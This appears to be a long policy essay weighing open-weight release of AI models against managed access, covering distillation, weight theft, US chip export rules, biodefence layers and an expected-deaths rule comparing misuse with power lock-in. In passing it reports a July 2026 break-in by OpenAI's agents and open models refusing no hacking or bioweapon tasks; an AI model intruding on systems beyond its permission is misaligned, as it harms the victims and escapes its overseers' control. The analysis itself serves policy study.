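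SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete the test. So a slightly weaker open model may already be more useful than the best closed one to someone who wants help with forbidden tasks.

Claude Opus 4 shows how briefly one company's precaution may last. Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. On 25 July, Alibaba published the weights of a version of Qwen 3 that scored 145.8 on Epoch's index, compared with 143.4 for Claude Opus 4. The margins of error overlap, and the index measures general ability, so Qwen may have been worse at virology. But if it was equally good, managed access to Claude Opus 4 delayed unrestricted access to that level of help by about two months.

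### How a capability spreads

Other developers can reach the same capability independently, possibly on a smaller budget than the leader's. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Later developers benefit from published research and better training methods. They also know the goal is achievable, which helps them decide where to spend their money.

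In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model thousands of questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's open models.

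People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason those models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot denied that distillation accounted for Kimi K3's gains. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for computing power.

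Distillation probably spreads some dangerous capabilities more easily than others. If a hosted model refuses to answer questions about biological weapons, a competitor cannot collect those answers. But it can still collect examples of good programming and careful reasoning, and much of a model's hacking ability comes from these.

Theft would eliminate the lag. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights, but weights have leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A company can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second but three months at one megabit a second. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the apocalyptic residual would gain access only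 if the thieves sold or published it.

### What Washington has done

Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can try to slow the next developer. The United States first used its export powers on hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everybody. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

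After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers and add them to the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for that reason. One of them, Z.AI, had been on the list since January 2025 on other grounds. Zhou describes a milder approach that relies on technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open models. The Next Web notes that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models reportedly covers only closed ones.

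In November the government restricted computing power instead. It already banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Overseas data centres must now identify the users they serve in China and several other countries, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Exporters also need a licence to supply any data centre that will give such companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

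The limit would slow a developer but not stop it. At a typical efficiency of 40 per cent, 750 H100 chips could do the computation that Epoch estimates was needed to train Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. A much larger model would take years. Chinese developers can also use chips they already have in China.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Going from six-month to yearly releases would raise the average age of a developer's newest model from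 three months to six, adding about three months to the average lag if nobody else published a strong model in between.

Z.AI has also shown one way around the shortage. In November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

The longer-term effect of US curbs on Chinese developers' use of overseas computing is uncertain. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term. (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He also thinks the curbs could make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign supplies, since they are learning to train on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says 2027 will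 be critical for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

The rule is also limited as a defence against misuse. It applies to Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights, so it gives nobody a reason to withhold a dangerous model, and it leaves American and European developers free to publish theirs.

### Whether the United States and China could agree

An agreement between the United States and China could cover what chip controls leave out. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September they agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety. In Shenzhen on 19 November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should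 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment covers the publication of model weights. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that in Shenzhen the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

A narrow agreement not to publish models that help with biological weapons would have two advantages over most arms control. First, each side would notice a violation at once because publication is public, whereas a secret weapons programme can stay hidden for years. Second, neither government would gain much by cheating. A pandemic that began with a Chinese model could kill people in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago, so each country has reason to stop its own companies from publishing such a model even if the other country doesn't do the same.

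The same reasoning does not apply to hacking. A government can use a hacking tool against a rival while protecting its most important systems, and it may see some benefit when criminals use a published model mainly against targets abroad. The two governments also worry about different things. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford as saying that Chinese AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

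Chip controls may make an agreement harder to reach. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and if the Chinese government expects its rival to use every available means to hold back Chinese industry, it may distrust a safety proposal from that rival. An agreement between the two countries would also need support from others, such as France, home of Mistral, which publishes strong models.

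### What a delay buys

Suppose that publishing a model's weights creates a 10 per cent chance of a successful attack each year. Over the next ten years, the chance of at least one attack is about 65 per cent if the weights come out today and 63 per cent if they come out in six months. The delay alone barely lowers the risk, but if governments and companies use the six months to halve the yearly chance of an attack, the ten-year figure falls to about 39 per cent.

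Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, based a policy on this idea in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that once one company has built an AI system with a new capability, the cost of building another falls quickly, so attempts to limit who has the capability will eventually fail. Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and wants governments to use it to prepare. AISI similarly sees the lag in hacking as time for defenders to prepare.

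A buffer helps only if the people who need to prepare know it has started. A company that finds a dangerous capability in testing can give hospitals and vaccine makers more time by warning them and giving defenders early access before the public can use the model. The buffer also ends in stages, because people without access to a data centre get a capability somewhat later than a well-funded group does. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a good home computer catch up with the best models within a year.

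Toner's proposal is more compatible with the case for restriction than her title suggests, because managed access is one way to lengthen the buffer. The two diverge if no affordable defence exists, because a longer buffer would then only postpone the disaster. Supporters of restriction would have to keep the model out of attackers' hands indefinitely.

### Defences against a biological attack

RAND recommends obstacles along the whole path to an attack. Its strategy has four layers: limiting access to dangerous information and tools, keeping attackers from getting materials, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack fast enough to contain it and find out who was responsible. In August 2026, the lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI had luckily not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology, according to Axios.

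If each of the four layers independently stops half of all attackers, about 6 per cent get through. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would remove much of the first layer. If the whole layer were lost, 12.5 per cent would get through, twice as many. To restore the original protection, each of the other three would have to stop about 60 per cent of attackers instead of half. Stronger defences can therefore make up for a lost layer if the layers are independent. They may not be, since a group skilled enough to defeat one layer will probably be better than average at defeating the others.

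DNA synthesis screening controls access to materials. Suppliers check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The larger suppliers have done this voluntarily since they formed a consortium in 2009. They account for most of the market, but an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise that policy. A government could require screening by law within a few months if it wanted to, so screening is one of the few biological defences that fit inside a six-month buffer. Suppliers can also update their software. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that existing programs had missed some AI-designed sequences, after working with suppliers on a fix.

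Early detection gives every later defence more time. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days earlier is about a thousand times smaller. Many countries began testing sewage for the COVID-19 virus during the pandemic, but a test for one known virus will miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything spreading unusually fast. This costs more, few places do it routinely, and a worldwide network would take years to build. A disease with a long silent period would be especially hard to notice. HIV, for example, spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981.

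Vaccine development cannot start in earnest until somebody has identified the agent. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, much faster than for any earlier disease. A year after that, a little over half of the world's population had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time to authorisation to 100 days. Even if it succeeds, factories will have to make billions of doses, and people will have to accept them. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, the type developed fastest in 2020.

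Protective equipment could cover much of that gap because it works without anyone knowing what the agent is. A well-fitting respirator filters an engineered virus just as well as a natural one, and reusable models last for months. Stockpiling takes money and factory time but no scientific advance. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks the country might need in a severe year-long pandemic. If a government ordered enough respirators for its essential workers at the start of an adaptation buffer, many of the respirators could arrive before the buffer ended. However, most people cannot wear a respirator all day, and stockpiles protect only the countries that buy them.

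Attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack, has been slow. The FBI took almost seven years to name Bruce Ivins as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. RAND values attribution because it could deter states, but it would do little to deter attackers who expect to die. RAND also describes preparedness in general as a deterrent, and this may work on some of those attackers, who may lose interest in an attack that is likely to fail.

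A buffer of four to seven months is long enough to tighten screening and order equipment, but far too short to build a detection network or the capacity to vaccinate the world. Governments that want those defences in time have to start building them before tests show that a model is dangerous.

### The balance between attack and defence

A new capability can help both attackers and defenders, and the offence–defence balance describes which it helps more. In software, this balance may change as tools improve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool finds each with probability p. Defenders search first and repair what they find, then attackers search independently with the same tool. On average, the attackers find 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defenders missed. If the tool finds 10 per cent of flaws, attackers are left with nine. They are left with 25 if it finds half, nine again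 if it finds 90 per cent, and about one if it finds 99 per cent. Improvement therefore favours attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019.

AI seems to be finding many more flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared. But in the simple model, defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone can exploit it. Epoch tested that assumption with Firefox, a browser whose code is public, so a repair can be visible before users receive the update. For six releases, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A patch that takes days to reach users may now be too slow, because attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. Browser makers can respond by sending out updates sooner after the repair becomes visible.

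The best-known example of open weights helping a defender came in July 2026, when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models had refused to help. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told reporters that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. In The Next Web, he points out that a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Hospitals and factories run old machines that nobody can switch off for an update, and some of the suppliers no longer exist. Both men have evidence for their views. Hugging Face has expert staff who could put an open model to use within hours, while a small hospital is free to download the same model but has nobody to run it. GLM-5.2 was also useful to Hugging Face because it does not refuse, which is what worries SaferAI.

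The example supports giving defenders a capable model that will answer them, but it does not show that everyone should have the weights, because a vetted service with emergency access could have met the same need if one had been ready in July.

AI helps attackers who use conventional weapons mainly by letting them plan better and solve technical problems faster, as the former Boko Haram members described. Police and intelligence services can use AI too, but they cannot remove the vulnerability of a crowded street the way developers can patch software. However, a bomb or a toxin harms only the people it reaches, so an attack that succeeds before defences adapt is tragic but limited in scale.

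Defences against an infectious disease take time to build, and the damage keeps growing in the meantime. AI may speed up the design of vaccines, but most of the delay comes from clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution. Far fewer defenders also need the model for vaccine design than for software security. Every organisation that runs software has to defend it, so there is a real case for making defensive tools available to millions of people at once. Only a few hundred teams design the world's vaccines, so an operator could vet them all. Publishing the model's weights would add far more potential attackers than vaccine designers.

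## Weighing mass-casualty risk against concentrated power

Restricting a dangerous model prevents some expected deaths for as long as the restriction holds, but it may also make lock-in more likely. A developer or government can put both effects in terms of expected deaths and compare them with a simple rule, which is to restrict the model if

c × H × T > k × L.

Here c is how much open release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe compared with managed access, and H is the number of people the catastrophe would kill. T is the number of years the restriction holds, k is how much the restriction raises the chance of lock-in, and L is the harm of lock-in, measured in deaths.

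The left side counts only the time before somebody else publishes an equally capable model, because attackers can use that model from then on. The right side has no T because k is the total increase in the chance that lock-in ever happens. A longer restriction would probably make k larger.

### Two worked cases

The two illustrative cases below count lock-in as equal to one billion deaths and assume a restriction of four months, roughly the lag between open and closed models. The pandemic case uses Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year. The devastation case assumes that open release adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 15 per cent of humanity (about 1.2 billion people), which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

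| | Pandemic case | Devastation case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year from open release | 100,000 | 12 million |
| Expected deaths that a four-month restriction averts | About 33,000 | About 4 million |
| Break-even increase in the chance of lock-in | 0.0033 percentage points (1 in 30,000) | 0.4 percentage points (1 in 250) |

In the pandemic case, open release breaks even when it cuts the chance of lock-in by 0.0033 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.9967 per cent. Nobody could detect so small a change, so people can easily believe in it or deny it depending on whether they fear concentrated power. The devastation case requires a change of 0.4 points, and it is much harder to believe that withholding one model for four months would have that large an effect. But no published test suggests that an existing model comes close to making devastation possible, which would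 probably require help with creating a new and far worse agent.

The same rule gives a capability threshold. With these values for T and L, each 0.001 percentage points of added lock-in risk is equivalent to 30,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who thinks a four-month restriction would add that much risk should restrict any model whose release would add more than 30,000 expected deaths a year. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 would reach that level. So would a 1 in 40,000 yearly chance of an attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity. A test that rules out moderate disasters may therefore still miss most of the expected harm.

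### Which inputs matter most

Doubling c, H or T doubles the break-even increase in the chance of lock-in, and doubling L halves it. The inputs people disagree about most therefore matter most. The table shows this increase, in percentage points, as one input changes at a time.

| Change | Pandemic case | Devastation case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0033 | 0.4 |
| Restriction holds for two months | 0.0017 | 0.2 |
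| Restriction holds for two years | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Catastrophe is ten times less likely | 0.00033 | 0.04 |
| Lock-in counts as 100 million deaths | 0.033 | 4 |
| Lock-in counts as 8 billion deaths | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

Recent measurements of the lag range from about two to ten months, so T is uncertain by a factor of about five. Expected deaths per year differ by a factor of 120 between the two cases, and people could reasonably choose values of L that differ by a factor of 80 or more. The least certain input is k, because the available guesses are for the total chance of lock-in, not the part that restricting one model would cause.

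Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a more detailed model, with thirteen uncertain inputs, to compare four policies: managed access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open release with default safeguards, and open release with minimal restrictions. Managed access did best overall in 18 per cent of the 2,048 combinations of inputs that Commey tried. That share was 2.5 per cent where opportunistic misuse did the least harm and 38 per cent where it did the most. The share was also lower, at 13 per cent instead of 26, when Commey assumed large one-off losses from controlled systems, such as political capture.

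These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Managed access was the best option in 8 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32 per cent with wider ones. Commey also takes the social harm of a catastrophe as given, so the model cannot be used to determine how bad lock-in or a pandemic would be. In a simplified version, Commey looks for a point at which attackers find substitutes so quickly that open release becomes better than control. There may be no such point, because control can be better at any speed if misuse is severe, as can release if the benefits are large.

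The simple rule leaves out the everyday benefits of open weights, which had a strong effect in Commey's model. A fuller rule would add to its right side the benefits lost during the restriction. If each death counts as a loss of one to ten million dollars, as Greenblatt assumes, averting the 33,000 deaths in the pandemic case is worth 33 to 330 billion dollars. Restriction would fail the test if outsiders lost more than that in four months, even with no risk of lock-in.

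A single value of T can also mislead, because some attackers find a substitute sooner than others. In Commey's model, a group that needs s years on average to find one has probability exp(−T/s) of still lacking it after T years. After four months, a well-connected group that needs two months on average has about a 14 per cent chance of still lacking the capability, while a group that needs a year has a 72 per cent chance. People who cannot find a substitute themselves must wait until somebody publishes one. Restriction therefore works best against lone and poorly funded attackers. It may delay volunteer programmers for longer than a state's hackers, and if those programmers would have prevented enough attacks, c could be negative.

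### Estimates of the chance of lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. The estimate appears in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan acknowledged that the figure involved guesswork and wrote that anyone who feared for their future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

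Caplan bases his estimate on how past totalitarian regimes ended. In *What the Future Holds*, he observes that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China adopted market reforms after Mao died, and Nazi Germany lost a war. To last, a regime would have to survive changes of leader and competition from freer countries. A world government would have no outside rivals, so Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could lead to totalitarianism by giving people a reason to create such a government.

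Caplan's overall estimate of 5 per cent depends heavily on the number of independent countries. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he would raise it to 25 per cent if only one country remained and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5 per cent estimate would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. Managed access to a few models does not merge any countries, so his main worry hardly applies to it.

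Another pair of Caplan's estimates is more relevant to the dispute over open weights. If genetic screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 3 per cent if people keep their reproductive freedom, and at 10 per cent if governments regulate the technology extensively. The difference of 7 percentage points is far larger than the break-even figure in either worked case. But it reflects different ways of running a society over a thousand years, and restricting one model for four months would be a very small step towards such control.

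80,000 Hours makes a rough estimate for the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. Spread evenly over his thousand years, Caplan's 5 per cent comes to about 0.5 per cent a century. The two figures are close, but their agreement is weak evidence because both rest on guesses and define the outcome differently.

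David Althaus, who studies risks from malevolent leaders, quotes 80,000 Hours' estimate as 1 in 30,000, about a ninetieth of the 1 in 330 on its page. Changing a few guesses can easily make that much difference. Althaus thinks there may be a more than 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a significant part of humanity's future and cause immense suffering. 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist an aspiring world ruler, but Althaus notes that autocracies often cooperate and already control perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the world economy.

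These estimates can help to judge which values of k are plausible. If the total chance of lock-in is 0.3 per cent, a four-month restriction in the pandemic case is worthwhile unless it accounts for more than about one ninetieth of that chance. If the total is 1 in 30,000, the restriction would have to account for all of it just to break even. In the devastation case, the break-even increase of 0.4 percentage points is larger than even the 0.3 per cent estimate. This does not quite prove that restriction is worthwhile, because an overall estimate averages over many possible policies, and the chance of lock-in could be higher than average under a strict one.

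### How bad lock-in would be

Counting lock-in as one billion deaths roughly means that each of eight billion people would lose an eighth of the value of their life. Many people would choose a higher number. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and the same share of today's world population would be two billion people. 80,000 Hours argues that being trapped under such a regime with little hope of recovery could be as bad as extinction or worse. However, a stable regime might have little reason to kill people, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* considers a future in which most people are politically powerless but materially well off.

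Whether the harm is permanent also matters. Bostrom describes a stricter version of his hypothesis, which replaces the 15 per cent threshold with existential catastrophe. This includes the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent ruin of its potential, so a tyranny that could never end might belong in the same category as extinction. An attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity probably would not, because the survivors could rebuild. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population recovered over about the next two centuries.

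Extinction is irreversible, whereas even a very durable tyranny might fall. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would last a hundred years on average, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance would last a thousand. People who call lock-in permanent assume that AI would bring this chance close to zero, for example by enforcing a dead ruler's goals. No regime has ever had such help, so the assumption is hard to test.

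If future generations count, either side can win the argument by assuming a large enough number of future lives. Suppose lock-in would ruin a trillion of them. A restriction in the pandemic case would then be wrong if it raised the chance of lock-in by more than about 1 in 30 million. A defender of restriction could reply that open release carries a one in a million chance of extinction, which would mean a million expected deaths with the same trillion lives at stake. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so the rule gives no useful answer at this scale. Both sides should at least count future people in the same way and be suspicious of a conclusion that changes when L is multiplied by a thousand.

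The two harms are also connected, because frightened governments might take emergency powers after an attack and keep them. If each pandemic in the pandemic case killed 30 million people, the 33,000 expected deaths on the left side of the rule would imply about a 0.11 per cent chance of a pandemic from four months of open release. If each pandemic also raised the chance of lock-in by one percentage point, this would add about 11,000 expected deaths to that side. Someone who fears lock-in therefore has a reason to prevent attacks, including by restricting a dangerous model.

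Concentrated power can also make mass killing more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it a crucial factor in the risk of catastrophic misuse, since the few people in control could misuse AI themselves. If Ćirković is right that totalitarianism radicalises people, concentrated power could also increase the number of attackers. But 80,000 Hours points out that misuse of biological weapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, and it finds the overall effect of concentrated power on other AI risks unclear.

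### Consent and legitimacy

Adding up expected deaths leaves out whether the people exposed have agreed to the risk. If the expected deaths are spread evenly over the world's population, the pandemic case adds a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 80,000 per person, and the devastation case adds about 1 in 670. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, or about 1 in 7,000. If asked, many people might accept the pandemic case's added risk in return for cheaper and freer AI, but far fewer would accept the devastation case's, which is about ten times the risk they face from road accidents.

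A risk that is small for each person can still have a large total cost. Caplan calculates on Econlib that preventing a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death for seven billion people is worth 70 billion dollars, at ten million dollars per life, although no sensible person would worry about a risk that small. A company that publishes a model imposes this kind of risk on people in countries where it has no customers and no court can hold it accountable.

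Restricting access also constrains people without their consent. 80,000 Hours notes that some philosophers consider political power and justice valuable in themselves. People who hold this view would object to a few people making every important decision even if the decisions were good and nobody died, so their objection can't be fully measured in deaths. They may still accept a temporary restriction if those affected have a say in it, but would reject a permanent one almost regardless of the harm it would prevent.

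How a government designs a restriction affects both its legitimacy and k. A restriction that expires after four months unless an independent body renews it gives its operator less chance to entrench itself than one without an end date. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise sharing them with several trusted parties, such as the US Congress and auditors. This limited sharing could lower k while keeping the model from most attackers. But 80,000 Hours also warns that more government oversight of AI companies could help officials seize power, even while making it harder for the companies to do so.

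A series of short restrictions can add up to a long one, just as small risks from successive releases accumulate. Thirty consecutive four-month restrictions, each on a newer model, would give the same few organisations exclusive access to the most capable systems for ten years. In the pandemic case, the thirty restrictions together would avert about a million expected deaths, but that benefit would be cancelled out if they raised the chance of lock-in by 0.1 percentage points. Each restriction might look harmless, but ten years of exclusive access could easily raise the chance of lock-in by more than thirty times as much as four months would.

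### Separate thresholds for separate capabilities

Withholding some capabilities takes much more power from outsiders than withholding others. Few people need help with pathogen design to earn a living, criticise a government or compete with a large company. But anyone who lacks an AI system that does excellent research may fall behind in science, business and AI development. The table applies the rule to three capabilities, with lock-in counted as one billion deaths and each restriction lasting four months. The values of k are invented, to show how much the threshold depends on them.

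| Capability withheld | What outsiders lose | Assumed increase in the chance of lock-in (k) | Expected deaths a year above which restriction is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pathogens | A tool that specialist teams need and an operator can vet them for | 0.0001 points | 3,000 |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | The means to protect their own systems from criminals and governments | 0.01 points | 300,000 |
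| General research | The ability to compete in science, business and AI | 0.1 points | 3 million |

Under these assumptions, the threshold for general research is a thousand times higher than the one for pathogen design. A release expected to add 100,000 deaths a year would fail the test if the model's only dangerous capability was pathogen design, but would pass if it was a general research model.

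Exclusive control of pathogen design might still give its holder some power. A government that had a new virus and a secret vaccine could threaten its enemies, and people without good tools for vaccine design would depend on those who had them. Giving vetted public health laboratories in several countries access would reduce both dangers without making the capability public.

Hacking capabilities give their holders more power, and in more ordinary circumstances. A government can use them to watch dissidents, disable a rival's equipment or steal a company's research. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that somebody could stage a coup by hacking into military AI systems. People without good tools of their own cannot check whether somebody is hacking them. Hacking also kills few people directly, so even a very damaging release would rarely reach 300,000 expected deaths a year. A fair comparison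 should also count economic harm. At $1 million to $10 million per death, the threshold of 300,000 deaths equals $0.3 trillion to $3 trillion a year.

Defenders of software also differ from one another more than most users do. Commey argues that additional maintainers know different programs, languages and local systems, so they can find flaws that more copies of one central service would miss. But access does not guarantee lasting power. In Commey's example from Ukraine, cheap drones helped a weaker army against a stronger one only until both sides had them and attacks became expensive to stop.

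Research capability is the hardest case because both restricting and publishing it could cause great harm. If only one company had an AI that could improve AI, it might gain a lead that nobody could close. If it published the model, many more groups could build dangerous successors, and Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful at about this level of capability. A high threshold for lock-in therefore doesn't show that publication is safe. Sharing the model with several independent institutions might reduce the company's advantage with much less risk than publishing the weights.

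Some existing frameworks already treat capabilities separately. Tse and colleagues adopt red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, along with yellow lines that warn a developer when a model is getting close to a red line. These lines reflect how much harm each capability could do, but not how much power people would lose if a developer withheld it. This omission could matter a great deal for persuasion, because a government or company with the only highly persuasive AI could use it against its critics.

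Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may need different treatment if attackers can more easily find a substitute for one, or if defenders can put one to use faster. These factors are a reason to set separate thresholds for biology and hacking, though Commey does not compare the two. Far more defenders need the tools in software, and they can use them sooner.

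### Models that do not divide neatly

A general model comes as a single set of weights. Its developer may want to withhold pathogen design and publish the rest, but the same training often improves both. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss, for example, nearly matched the closed o3 on practical biological knowledge. Even a developer with separate thresholds would have to make a single decision about whether to release such a model.

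If the developer has to withhold everything, outsiders lose the model's general research ability along with its help with pathogens. In the illustrative table, k then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1 points, and the threshold rises from 3,000 to about 3 million expected deaths a year. A model that would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year would be below the threshold for withholding the whole model but far above the threshold for withholding only the dangerous part. The developer should first try to separate the dangerous part rather than simply publish the model, because with those numbers separation would avert most of the deaths while concentrating power very little.

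Data filtering may let developers release models that lack specialised biological knowledge. A developer that cannot remove the knowledge can host the model and refuse dangerous biology requests from anyone it has not vetted. Most outsiders could then still use the model's research ability, though they would depend on the operator for continued access. They would probably lose less power than if the developer gave them nothing, but more than if they had a filtered model of their own.

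Separate thresholds are easiest to apply where the dangerous knowledge is narrow and few people need it, as with pathogen design. A strict threshold for software would take more power away from outsiders and be harder to enforce than one for biology, because hacking skills overlap with ordinary programming.

Even a well-separated model would need new tests as its general ability improved, because it could cross the biological threshold without its developer adding anything about pathogens to the training data. The developer therefore has to test the whole model in every dangerous field before each release, including those where the previous version was safe.
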